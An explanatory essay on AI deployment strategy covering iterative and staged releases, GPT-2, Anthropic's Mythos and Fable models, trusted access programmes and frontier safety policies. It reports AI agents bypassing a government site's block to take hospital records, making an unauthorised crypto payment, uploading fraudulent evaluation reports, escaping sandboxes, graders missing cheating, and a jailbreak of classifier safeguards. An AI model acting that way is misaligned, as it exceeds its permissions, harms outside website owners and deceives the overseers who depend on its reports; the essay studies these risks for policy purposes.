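Some kinds of adaptation are quick. Lehane cites OpenAI president Greg Brockman's idea of a "defenders window", a limited period when defenders can use leading models to repair weaknesses before attackers have equally strong ones. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, considers the need for defensive systems the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, though he says it must not excuse recklessness (quoted in Willison, 2026). The window only helps defenders who get the models early and have enough staff to act on the results. A small hospital with old computers and no security team may still be vulnerable when the window closes.

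### Small steps and irreversible harm

OpenAI hoped that deploying weaker systems first would minimise situations in which people have only "one shot to get it right". If a small step goes wrong, the harm will probably be limited, and the developer can correct the fault before the next step.

Many small steps are not automatically safer than one large one. If ten releases each carry a 1% chance of an irreversible disaster, the total risk is about 10%. A single large step would be more dangerous only if its risk were higher than about 10%. It might well be, since the developer would take it without having learned from smaller releases.

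But the argument depends on people being able to correct mistakes, and they cannot correct all of them. Nobody can recall downloaded weights, or a pathogen after it has spread. Altman uses pathogens as an example of a danger that no AI company can handle alone, and wants society to build defences that would work against any pathogen. Such defences could take years to build.

OpenAI developed its strategy of gradual deployment, which it calls "iterative deployment", when the stakes were much lower. Altman now calls the company's nervousness about releasing GPT-2's weights "misplaced", but says the experience led it to discover the strategy. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to reach the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways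 to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

A mistake in releasing such a model could do far more damage than any mistake with GPT-2. Deployment is therefore most dangerous as a way to learn the lessons most relevant to AGI. OpenAI partly anticipated this in 2023, when it said it was becoming more cautious as its systems got closer to AGI.

### Access, power and the race

Altman describes two possible futures, one where a handful of companies control superintelligence and another where power is spread among many people. He wants to bring about the second by putting general AI in as many hands as possible. Falling costs make this easier. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that the cost of a given level of AI ability had recently been falling about 40-fold a year.

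However, access to a model does not give users control over it. A ChatGPT subscriber can use the model to draft a contract or learn chemistry, but OpenAI sets the price, writes the rules and can withdraw the service. Altman accepts that access is not enough and wants democratic processes to settle key decisions about AI.

In 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* called for "strong public oversight" of decisions to deploy the most powerful systems, but said the company did not yet know how to design a mechanism for public input. Three years later, Lehane wrote that leading laboratories still largely set their own rules for managing the risks. Publishing a model's weights gives users, including attackers, much more control over it.

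Releases also speed up the race, because a successful product shows rivals what is possible and brings in money for the next training run. In 2023, OpenAI listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the reasons it might change its deployment plans. If developers learned as much about safety from a release as from three months of laboratory work, but the release also brought dangerous models six months closer, it could easily do more harm than good.

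Nobody can measure these effects well, because nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. Defenders of gradual deployment can reply that rivals would have released similar products anyway. This reply is more convincing now, when several companies have models of similar strength, than it was when ChatGPT came out.

### What OpenAI's published incidents taught, and who paid

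After its agents hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI set up a web page to disclose cases of misbehaving agents. By mid-October it had published 19 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). The earliest was from January and the latest from 6 October. Most were from May or June, and OpenAI took months to find or disclose them.

In one case, a government website blocked an internal model's request for data. The model got round the controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed records, although its written reasoning repeatedly included doubts about whether this was ethical. The AI system grading its work did not consistently mark the behaviour as a problem. In another case, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet during a test and made an unauthorised payment from it, after reasoning that the money was "effectively abandoned". In the October case, one of OpenAI's automated graders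 tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation.

OpenAI learned lessons from these cases. It says it has since improved its grading, blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, and extended its monitoring to all such work. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues that if a grader misses cheating, it rewards the cheating and makes it more likely. Anthropic has disclosed similar escapes from a test environment. According to IT Pro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, the companies largely blamed small operational mistakes that left agents with internet access, and tasks so difficult that agents resorted to cheating. These lessons probably apply to stronger models too, because bad grading would also reward them for cheating.

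But the incidents are weak evidence for the benefits of public release. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* reports that the six cases OpenAI disclosed in September arose during the training and evaluation of unreleased models. The agents affected outsiders before OpenAI released the models behind them.

Documents from the Australian parliament show how slowly news of the Medicare breach travelled.

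| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | An internal agent researching medical spending hacks the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's security team finds the email |
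| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learn of the breach |

The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The company told the agency by email that it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information. It sent the email 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after recording the incident. In American time, that was 9 September, the day Lehane's post called for "prompt written notice" to organisations whose security AI models circumvent. The prime minister said that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). The government caused some of the later delay, since the news took nine days to get from the inbox to his office.

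Outsiders discovered the agents' activity without OpenAI's help. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* describes more than 15,000 edits that agents reportedly made to DseWiki, a German-language coding forum. OpenAI had chosen not to disclose the incident because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared". Researchers also found nearly 30 edits on a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, according to Fortune (2026). At Vanderbilt University, agents requested one web address tens of thousands of times and left a user's access key in a public log.

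ChatGPT users accept some risk in return for a service, but the owners of these websites had not agreed to take part in an experiment. Services Australia's staff spent days confirming and repairing a weakness they might have fixed in August if OpenAI had told them. They did benefit from learning about the weakness, since it already existed, but OpenAI knew first and didn't tell them for weeks. Gradual deployment is supposed to help society adapt as well as help developers learn, and society can't adapt to incidents it hasn't heard about.

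The 19 cases are weak evidence of how often agents misbehave, because they include only what OpenAI found and chose to publish. Nineteen is tiny compared with billions of runs, but outsiders found some of the activity first, so the company's own searches and disclosures were clearly incomplete.

### When the strongest models stay inside the company

Public releases can look gradual even when a company's internal capabilities are growing very fast. In the table, which uses invented numbers, the public model improves by one point a month. The internal model starts three points ahead and improves by three points a month because it speeds up the company's research.

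| | Start | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| Internal model | 3 | 21 | 39 |
| Gap | 3 | 15 | 27 |

After a year, the company has a model that the public would not get for another 27 months at the same pace of release. Users cannot find the internal model's faults, and governments are adapting to AI much weaker than what already exists. The company could take a dangerous step without outsiders knowing, and its staff would have much better AI than everyone else. All four claims for gradual deployment weaken as the gap grows.

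Outsiders do not know how large the real gap is. Fortune (2026) reported in September that several OpenAI teams had stopped holding office hours to help researchers, because agents now handled much of that work. But people still had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks that took four to eight hours.

The difference in safeguards is easier to see because the Medicare agent lacked protections that public models have. OpenAI has tried to narrow this difference. It introduced a compulsory alignment evaluation for Astra before wider internal deployment. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

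Withholding a dangerous model from the public can protect people from misuse, but if the company keeps using the model itself, the gap between its AI and the public's grows. Anyone who worries about a few companies holding too much power therefore has a good reason to want earlier releases. The public also encounters that level of AI later, and the shock is greater. A rival might also release an equally strong model without warning, causing the sudden jump that gradual deployment is supposed to prevent.

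Earlier releases would not slow progress on the internal model, though, and their revenue might speed it up. They would also give attackers the model sooner. Companies could reduce the public's ignorance without a general release by publishing test results and incident reports for their internal models. Without faster releases, they could keep the capability gap from growing only by slowing their internal progress. In the example, the gap would stay at three points if the internal model also improved by one point a month. Amodei's proposed waiting period is a modest attempt at such a slowdown.

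### When OpenAI thinks AI should slow down

OpenAI's view of what might need to slow down has become broader since 2023.

| Date | What might slow or stop | When |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | OpenAI's continuous deployment | If the harms of release, such as misuse, disruption or a faster race, begin to outweigh the benefits |
| November 2025 | Development across the whole field | As AI gets closer to improving itself, if safety research supports a slowdown |
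| April 2026 | OpenAI's further work | When serious alignment, safety or social problems need solving first |
| September 2026 | Development or deployment of a particular system | When OpenAI cannot make the system safe enough |
| November 2026 | Growth in superintelligence's abilities relative to people's | Until developers show that they have enough safeguards for the next threshold |

In July 2026, after running into practical problems, OpenAI paused an internal deployment to build new safeguards. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Mowshowitz praised the pause but complained that people had come to expect misaligned models and reacted only when the misalignment interfered with a planned deployment.

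In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Altman told Heath, "I think it is a good time to slow down" (quoted in Mowshowitz). OpenAI had stopped training Astra for two weeks, and a larger training run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, cited the Hugging Face hack and early evidence of Astra's hacking ability. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

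OpenAI's 2023 examples of what might change its deployment plans did not include misbehaviour by unreleased models. But in the same post, OpenAI said that independent review before training might become important and called for public standards on when to stop a training run. The later statements therefore extend the earlier reasoning more than they reverse it. In April 2026, Altman still described iterative deployment as "one of the most important things we've figured out", although he could imagine periods when OpenAI would have to give users less power to make society more resilient.

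In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman propose limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. They want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They also suggest measuring AI progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Two models with the same perplexity could still differ in how likely they are to deceive people, so the score could not replace tests of behaviour.

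They also argue for shared rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

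## Ways of staging a release, from GPT-2 to Claude Mythos

Staged release means giving access to a single system in steps, by model size, user group or feature. In 2019, OpenAI published larger and larger versions of GPT-2 over nine months. In 2026, Anthropic gave more and more organisations access to its Mythos models, then released a version to the public that blocks risky requests.

### The options from closed to open

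| Who has access | What the developer can observe | What it can limit | What it can reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own staff | All use, if it keeps and checks the logs | Users, tasks and internet access | Access, but not harm that agents have already done outside |
| Selected partners | Requests and answers, plus partners' reports | Purposes, by contract | A partner's access, but not what it has learned |
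| Verified users | Requests and answers from people it has identified | What each group can ask for | Single accounts or a whole programme |
| Paying customers, through an interface with safeguards | Requests and answers, but often little about the customer's own users | Kinds of request and volume of use | Access, though customers' products may stop working |
| The general public | Far more conversations than staff could read | Kinds of request, through automatic filters | The whole service, at a high cost to users |
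| Anyone who downloads the weights | Only what users choose to reveal | Licence terms, which are hard to enforce | Almost nothing |

Every row but the last describes hosted access, where the model runs on computers that the developer or a cloud company controls. Users send requests to those computers, so the developer can filter requests, close accounts or switch the model off. Someone who has the weights can run the model in private, retrain it to remove its refusals and pass it on.

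Even with hosted access, a developer may see less than the table suggests, because some business customers have contracts under which the developer keeps no record of their conversations. In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring that conversations with its most capable models be stored for 30 days, partly because attackers can spread an attack over many separate requests. By November it had loosened the rule. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, eligible customers can keep their old contracts until the company launches a system that checks conversations on the customer's own infrastructure.

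Events that June also showed how quickly a developer can withdraw hosted access. Three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using it, including Anthropic's own foreign employees (Willison, 2026, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*). Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that access would return on 1 July, 19 days after the order. But withdrawing a hosted model does not erase the code users have already written with it, or the answers they have collected to train their own models.

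### GPT-2: four sizes in nine months

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it published only the smallest of four versions. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) explains that the company feared people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others by email and automate abuse on social media. OpenAI planned to study each version before releasing the next, and to give the public time to learn to distrust what they read.

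The table gives each version's size in parameters, another word for weights. The credibility scores come from a study by Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain of Politiwatch.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Mean credibility (1 to 10) | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Not tested | A paper on GPT-2 |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 | Sample texts from all four sizes and a simple detector |
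| August | 774 million | 6.72 | The first version of the report |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 | An updated report and a stronger detector |

Kreps and McCain began with hand-picked news stories. Readers found those from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time. The two larger versions scored around 75%, statistically similar to real *New York Times* articles. Because picking the best of 20 or so outputs overstates a model's typical quality, the researchers ran a second study in which the only filtering was by software that removed stray material such as advertisements. For each model, 200 people each read a different story that continued the first sentence of an article about the seizure of a North Korean ship, then rated how believable, accurate and clear it was.

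The 355-million-parameter version did significantly worse than the others, but the difference between the two largest was not statistically significant. Many readers noticed mistakes but explained them away because the story seemed plausible. Several suspected fake news, but none suggested that the author wasn't human. By August, then, most of the persuasive power the study could measure was already public, so holding back the largest version for another three months did little to protect readers.

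OpenAI also tested whether software could detect GPT-2's writing. A simple detector was 88% accurate for the smallest version and 74% for the largest, on an even mix of human and machine text where guessing would be right half the time. Its accuracy rose to 97% and 93% when GPT-2 chose each word from only the 40 most likely candidates. Retraining GPT-2 on Amazon reviews cut a detector's accuracy to 76%. The detector OpenAI published in November, built on a different language model, detected the largest version's text about 95% of the time.

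The detector's 95% accuracy is less useful than it looks, because people wrote most of the text online in 2019. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 posts are machine-written and the detector classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It catches 95 machine-written posts but also flags 495 human ones, so only about one in six flagged posts is machine-written. Solaiman and colleagues expected websites to also use other clues, such as how fast an account writes and how many accounts share an internet address.

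The detection work also revealed a weakness in staging by size. Detectors trained on text from a large version worked well on text from smaller ones, but less well the other way round. People who prepared using only the small model would have been less ready for the big one. OpenAI partly solved this in May by publishing sample texts from all four sizes, which helped people build detectors without giving anyone the larger models.

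Four outside groups studied GPT-2 more closely under contract. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute retrained it on jihadist, white supremacist, anarchist and Marxist-Leninist writing, and found that it quickly picked up each ideology's vocabulary. An existing fake-news detector missed most of the retrained model's output. The standard contract required progress updates every four weeks and a draft of any publication 30 days in advance. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds.

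### What OpenAI learned about misuse

OpenAI watched public forums where people had organised disinformation or hate campaigns. Some users discussed misusing GPT-2, mostly after the press coverage in February, but they showed little technical skill and were discussing it less by mid-May. OpenAI found no malicious code and no large-scale misuse. It warned that this method could not detect governments or sophisticated criminals, who do not plan in public.

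The lack of visible misuse may mean that GPT-2 was never very dangerous, as Altman now believes, or that the delay discouraged unskilled users until they lost interest. The evidence can't show which explanation is right, because there is no comparison case in which OpenAI released everything in February. The first seems more likely, because unskilled users did not begin large-scale misuse of the 774-million-parameter version either, even though it was almost as convincing as the largest.

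OpenAI soon lost control of the timetable. A student at the Technical University of Munich replicated GPT-2 and planned to publish the result, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Two students at Brown University published a similar model in August, partly to prove that it was possible. A model like the largest GPT-2 was therefore available after about six months instead of nine. Before the announcement, OpenAI did not know whether other laboratories were close to building one, and it could later learn little about how replication attempts were going. Solaiman and colleagues therefore recommended better communication between developers.

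### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Seven years later, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview because it could be used to attack software. *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 7 April that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. In a few weeks it had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The model found nearly all of these flaws without human guidance.

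Anthropic expected other developers to build models with similar abilities soon, so it gave Claude Mythos to people who maintain important software to let them fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. The eleven named partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

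Anthropic reported that by late May, it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The main difficulty had shifted from finding flaws to confirming them, telling the software's maintainers, and writing and distributing fixes. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the project (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

Anthropic benefits commercially when people think its models are uniquely powerful, so outside tests are an important check on its claims. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, describes "a step up over previous frontier models" at a time when such capabilities were already improving quickly. In one of the institute's simulated networks, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten.

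The fullest review is Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It separates finding a flaw from building an exploit, the code that takes advantage of the flaw. To measure exploit-building, it combines about fifteen benchmarks into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released later in the same month as Mythos Preview, was about three months ahead.

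Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Serious flaws reported by 21 major organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But the partners had also begun spending far more on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better than earlier tools. Epoch AI thinks the model's practical advantage lay more in judging which flaws were real and serious than in finding them.

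These findings support Anthropic's decision to restrict the model, though for a narrower reason than the company gave. If many tools can already find software flaws, the new danger is that far more people could turn a known flaw into a working attack. Organisations that are slow to install patches would then be most at risk.

### One model, two versions

Anthropic said in April that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. Nine weeks later it released an improved model of the same class to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company had gone from judging all existing safeguards insufficient to launching publicly. In the month before the launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on safeguards.

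Anthropic's system card describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model. In Fable, separate AI systems called classifiers check for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user sees a notice. In early data, more than 95% of sessions never triggered this fallback. Mythos 5 lacks some of these restrictions, and Anthropic first offered it only to organisations that already had Mythos Preview.

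| Date in 2026 | Public version | Restricted version |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | None | Mythos Preview, for about 50 organisations |
| 2 June | None | Mythos Preview, for about 150 more |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | Mythos 5, for existing partners |
| 12 June to 1 July | Suspended | Suspended, then restored for some US organisations |
| 6 October | Fable 5.1, already available | Mythos 5.1, for security teams that apply and qualify |
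| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2, for qualifying security and life-science organisations |

The design depends on the classifiers, because the public model could do the dangerous work if the classifiers failed. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that would get a wide range of dangerous ones past the safeguards. They did not find one, although the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

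The June suspension began with a narrower jailbreak. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to Anthropic, this was routine defensive work, and several weaker models could find the same flaws. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

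Anthropic has since reduced such mistakes. It launched both November versions on the same day, again from one underlying model (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests and that Anthropic says the model's safeguards are as strong as before. Outside the restricted subjects, the public loses little. On a benchmark of scientific work by AI agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%.

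In April, defenders had a Mythos-class model while nobody else did. In November, they got the new model at the same time as other users but were allowed to use it for more things. That advantage lasts only as long as the classifiers hold and no equivalent model is available elsewhere, so a universal jailbreak found on launch day would eliminate it immediately.

### OpenAI's trusted access programme

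OpenAI's programme for security work, Trusted Access for Cyber, also adjusts permissions to match the user. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) sets out three levels:

- Everyone gets GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards.
- Verified defenders get GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals, for jobs such as analysing malicious software or checking that a repair works.
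- A smaller group responsible for critical infrastructure gets GPT-5.5-Cyber, which also helps with authorised attacks on live systems to test their defences.

OpenAI illustrates the levels with a published flaw in a popular web framework. The standard model refuses to write an exploit for it. The version for verified defenders writes one and runs it against a test server, but will not attack a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber will attack live sites too, after stricter checks on the user. Users of the most permissive models have to protect their accounts with phishing-resistant logins, since a stolen account would give an attacker the same permissions.

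At first, OpenAI and Anthropic differed mainly in how many people they gave access to. Neowin reported that OpenAI opened an earlier security model to thousands of developers in April, while Anthropic limited Mythos to a few companies. A wide programme reaches more defenders but makes it harder to check each one. OpenAI also had less reason to limit access if its model was less dangerous. The Decoder described GPT-5.5-Cyber as roughly equal to Mythos on cyberattack benchmarks, but Epoch AI's review gives reasons to doubt this. Some early comparisons used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos Preview, and others used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. OpenAI itself said GPT-5.5-Cyber was more permissive than GPT-5.5, but not significantly more capable.

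By October, Anthropic had moved towards OpenAI's approach, offering three levels of access that security teams could apply for. OpenAI had become more restrictive with at least one model. In June it delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request and released it first to a small group of vetted partners, according to a Reuters report cited in TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'*.

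### How soon open-weight models catch up

A restricted model gives defenders an advantage only until attackers can download something equivalent. Attackers could already download models capable of some of the work that made Mythos famous. The security start-up AISLE claims that even small open-weight models recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased in April. But recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in millions of lines of code, so this is little evidence of how well those models would do in a full search. In June, the open-weight Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to find, and reproduced the exploit. The task didn't require Mythos-level skill, however, and Anthropic had an interest in publicising the result because it made the jailbreak of Fable 5 look harmless.

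Epoch AI's estimate allows a rough calculation of when an open-weight model will match Mythos Preview at building exploits, which neither case shows. If the best models followed the earlier trend, another developer would reach that level about seven months after April 2026, in November. Assuming open-weight models trail the best ones by six months, they would reach it around May 2027. Epoch AI's whole interval gives a range of January to November 2027 for open-weight models. Faster progress would bring the date forward.

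### A rival releases an equivalent model at once

Suppose one developer gives a powerful hacking model only to defenders, planning to keep it from everyone else for six months. The next day, a rival releases an equally capable model to the public. If the rival publishes the weights, the defenders' head start shrinks from six months to a day. If the rival instead offers hosted access with good safeguards, attackers have to get past the safeguards first, and defenders may keep much of their lead.

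Once the rival has released its model without restrictions, keeping the first model restricted prevents little harm, because attackers who already have one model gain much less from a second. Defenders excluded from the first model still lose about as much as before, so its developer should admit many more of them, as fast as it can verify them. The developer would still have good reasons not to publish its own weights, which might turn out to be more dangerous than the rival's.

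The developer may not know whether the rival's model is equivalent. Well-informed people thought GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview until harder tests became available. A company losing customers to a rival could easily convince itself that the models are equal and drop its restrictions too soon, so outside testers should compare them. Governments could ask all the developers in their territory to wait, as the US government did with GPT-5.6, but they cannot do the same with foreign open-weight models.

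### Someone steals the weights

Stolen weights are worse than a rival's hosted release, because the thief gets the model without any account checks, monitoring or classifiers. R&D World notes that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, so under Anthropic's current design, a thief who took Fable would also have Mythos. The classifiers are separate systems that the thief could leave behind.

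The closest precedent for a theft of Mythos is the leak of Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion. In 2022, Stability AI offered the model as a hosted service before releasing the weights, and *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked 12 days later. Stability AI intended to publish them anyway, so the leak only cut short a planned delay. A theft of Mythos would be more serious because Anthropic never meant to publish its weights.

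The number of partners matters most when each receives a copy of the model. OpenAI gave some GPT-2 partners the model itself, and Solaiman and colleagues warned that adding partners raised the chance of a leak. If each partner had an independent 0.5% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be 22% with 50 partners and 63% with 200. Glasswing partners use Mythos through hosted services, so a careless partner could expose its account but not the weights. The main risk is then that someone steals the weights from the developer or the cloud companies that run the model, and limiting the number of users does little to reduce that risk.

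A thief would still need expensive chips to run a model this large, which favours governments and rich criminal groups. If the developer discovers the theft, it should tell defenders and quickly give them more access, since attackers already have the model. If it does not discover the theft, it may keep defenders waiting for months to protect a model that has already been stolen.

### When staging buys useful time

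The time gained from a staged release is most useful when defenders can use it to create lasting protection. Later attackers can't exploit a flaw that Glasswing partners repaired, whichever model the attackers use, provided people install the repair. GPT-2's staged release offered less lasting protection because, although OpenAI could publish better detectors, nobody could remove readers' willingness to believe a plausible story.

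The head start also has to be long enough for maintainers to repair the flaws that are found. If they could repair 2,000 serious flaws a month, clearing 10,000 would take five months, and adding more searchers would only lengthen the queue. Funding maintainers may then achieve more than giving another hundred companies access. The first public release came nine weeks after the first restricted one, so much of Glasswing's benefit depends on what happened after those nine weeks.

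A developer can use the delay to improve its safeguards as well. In April, Anthropic planned to try new safeguards on a weaker Opus model before relying on them for a Mythos-class one. OpenAI used what it learned from smaller versions of GPT-2 to decide about releasing larger ones. Waiting achieves much less if the developer runs no tests and gives defenders no access in the meantime.

### Who loses from being excluded

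Some people without access to Mythos Preview benefit from it anyway. A hospital that runs Linux is safer when the Linux Foundation fixes flaws in Linux. But the hospital may also use specialised software from a small supplier outside the programme, and nobody will have searched that software for flaws. Large technology companies got Mythos Preview first because so many people depend on their products, but early access also gave them an advantage over smaller competitors.

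Scientists lost the most from Fable 5's safeguards, since most of their biology and chemistry questions went to the older model. Pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported an immediate backlash to the launch from AI researchers. Anthropic had also limited some of Fable 5's abilities without telling users. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the company reversed this within a day or so of the launch, after AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". A hidden limit is worse for a researcher than an open refusal, because it can spoil an experiment without the researcher knowing why.

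Access has also depended on nationality. When the US government eased its controls on Mythos 5 in late June, a set of American organisations regained access first, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign partners. In September, only selected US organisations were invited to use Mythos 5.1 for biology. Under such restrictions, a security team in Kenya or Brazil has weaker tools to defend against the same attackers.

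Letting a developer pick its own early users can also reduce scrutiny, because those who find embarrassing faults may fear losing access to the next model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) therefore proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access. The board could include critics and people from neglected fields whom a company might overlook. It would need technical staff and the developer's confidential test results, and it would have to decide quickly, because early access is of little use once everyone else has the model.

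## What safety policies require of developers

Developers mostly decide for themselves who gets a model and when. Their main written constraint is a frontier safety policy, which sets out the dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it must do when a model has them. METR introduced the idea in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic adopted the first policy that September, and twelve developers had one by 2025.

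### Predictions, aspirations, commitments and duties

Companies make several kinds of statements about safety, and only some are binding. The first three examples in the table come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and the fourth comes from California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53).

| Kind of statement | Example | How the company could break it |
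|---|---|---|
| Prediction | "We broadly expect to lead the industry in practices that reduce the risks" | It cannot; the prediction can only be wrong |
| Aspiration | "We will aim to minimize redactions to the public version of the report" | By not trying |
| Conditional commitment | "We will delay AI development and deployment as needed to achieve this" | By going ahead when the condition holds |
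| Legal duty | "A large frontier developer shall write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework | By failing to do so, for which the state can sue |

The third example applies only if Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors, and "this" refers to a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second and third examples both begin with "We will", so readers have to look closely at what follows.

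A developer's aspirations can be more precise than its commitments. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways round its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. It aimed to do this by 1 January 2027, with "moderate confidence" of success, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met the goal on 6 October. By contrast, outsiders cannot check Amodei's commitment to stop if Anthropic came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, because it depends on what the company believes.

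### The parts of a policy

Most policies have five parts, which Anthropic's rules on chemical and biological weapons illustrate:

- **Capability threshold:** a model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use weapons with catastrophic potential.
- **Test:** Anthropic's experts evaluate the model and present their evidence in a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months.
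- **Required safeguards:** classifiers block dangerous requests, trusted users can get exemptions, and security controls protect the weights from theft.
- **Decision-maker:** the chief executive and a designated member of staff, the Responsible Scaling Officer, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead.
- **Amendment:** the same two people propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors.

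Safeguards depend on test results, so a developer that underestimates a model's abilities can leave it without the safeguards it needs. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

### The policies at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

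Anthropic's current policy is version 3.4, from July 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April of that year. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, but still used the framework's thresholds to classify Astra in September. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which applies to Google DeepMind, is version 3.1, from April.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
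|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover internal use? | Yes, for internal models that pose significantly more risk than those already assessed | Yes, including safeguards during development for the most dangerous capabilities | Yes, since 2025, for large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research |
| What triggers a halt? | A highly capable model without a strong safety argument, but only in two competitive situations | "High" capability without adequate safeguards halts release; "Critical" capability without them halts development | A critical capability level without an adequate safety case halts release |
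| Can a rival's conduct relax the rules? | Yes | Yes, if the rival has released a comparable system without comparable safeguards | The February 2025 version made adoption of the protocols partly dependent on other developers |
| Who checks compliance? | Executives, the board, the trust, staff and some outside reviewers | An internal Safety Advisory Group, leadership and a board committee, with four outside assessors since November | Internal governance bodies, with outsiders "where required or appropriate" |

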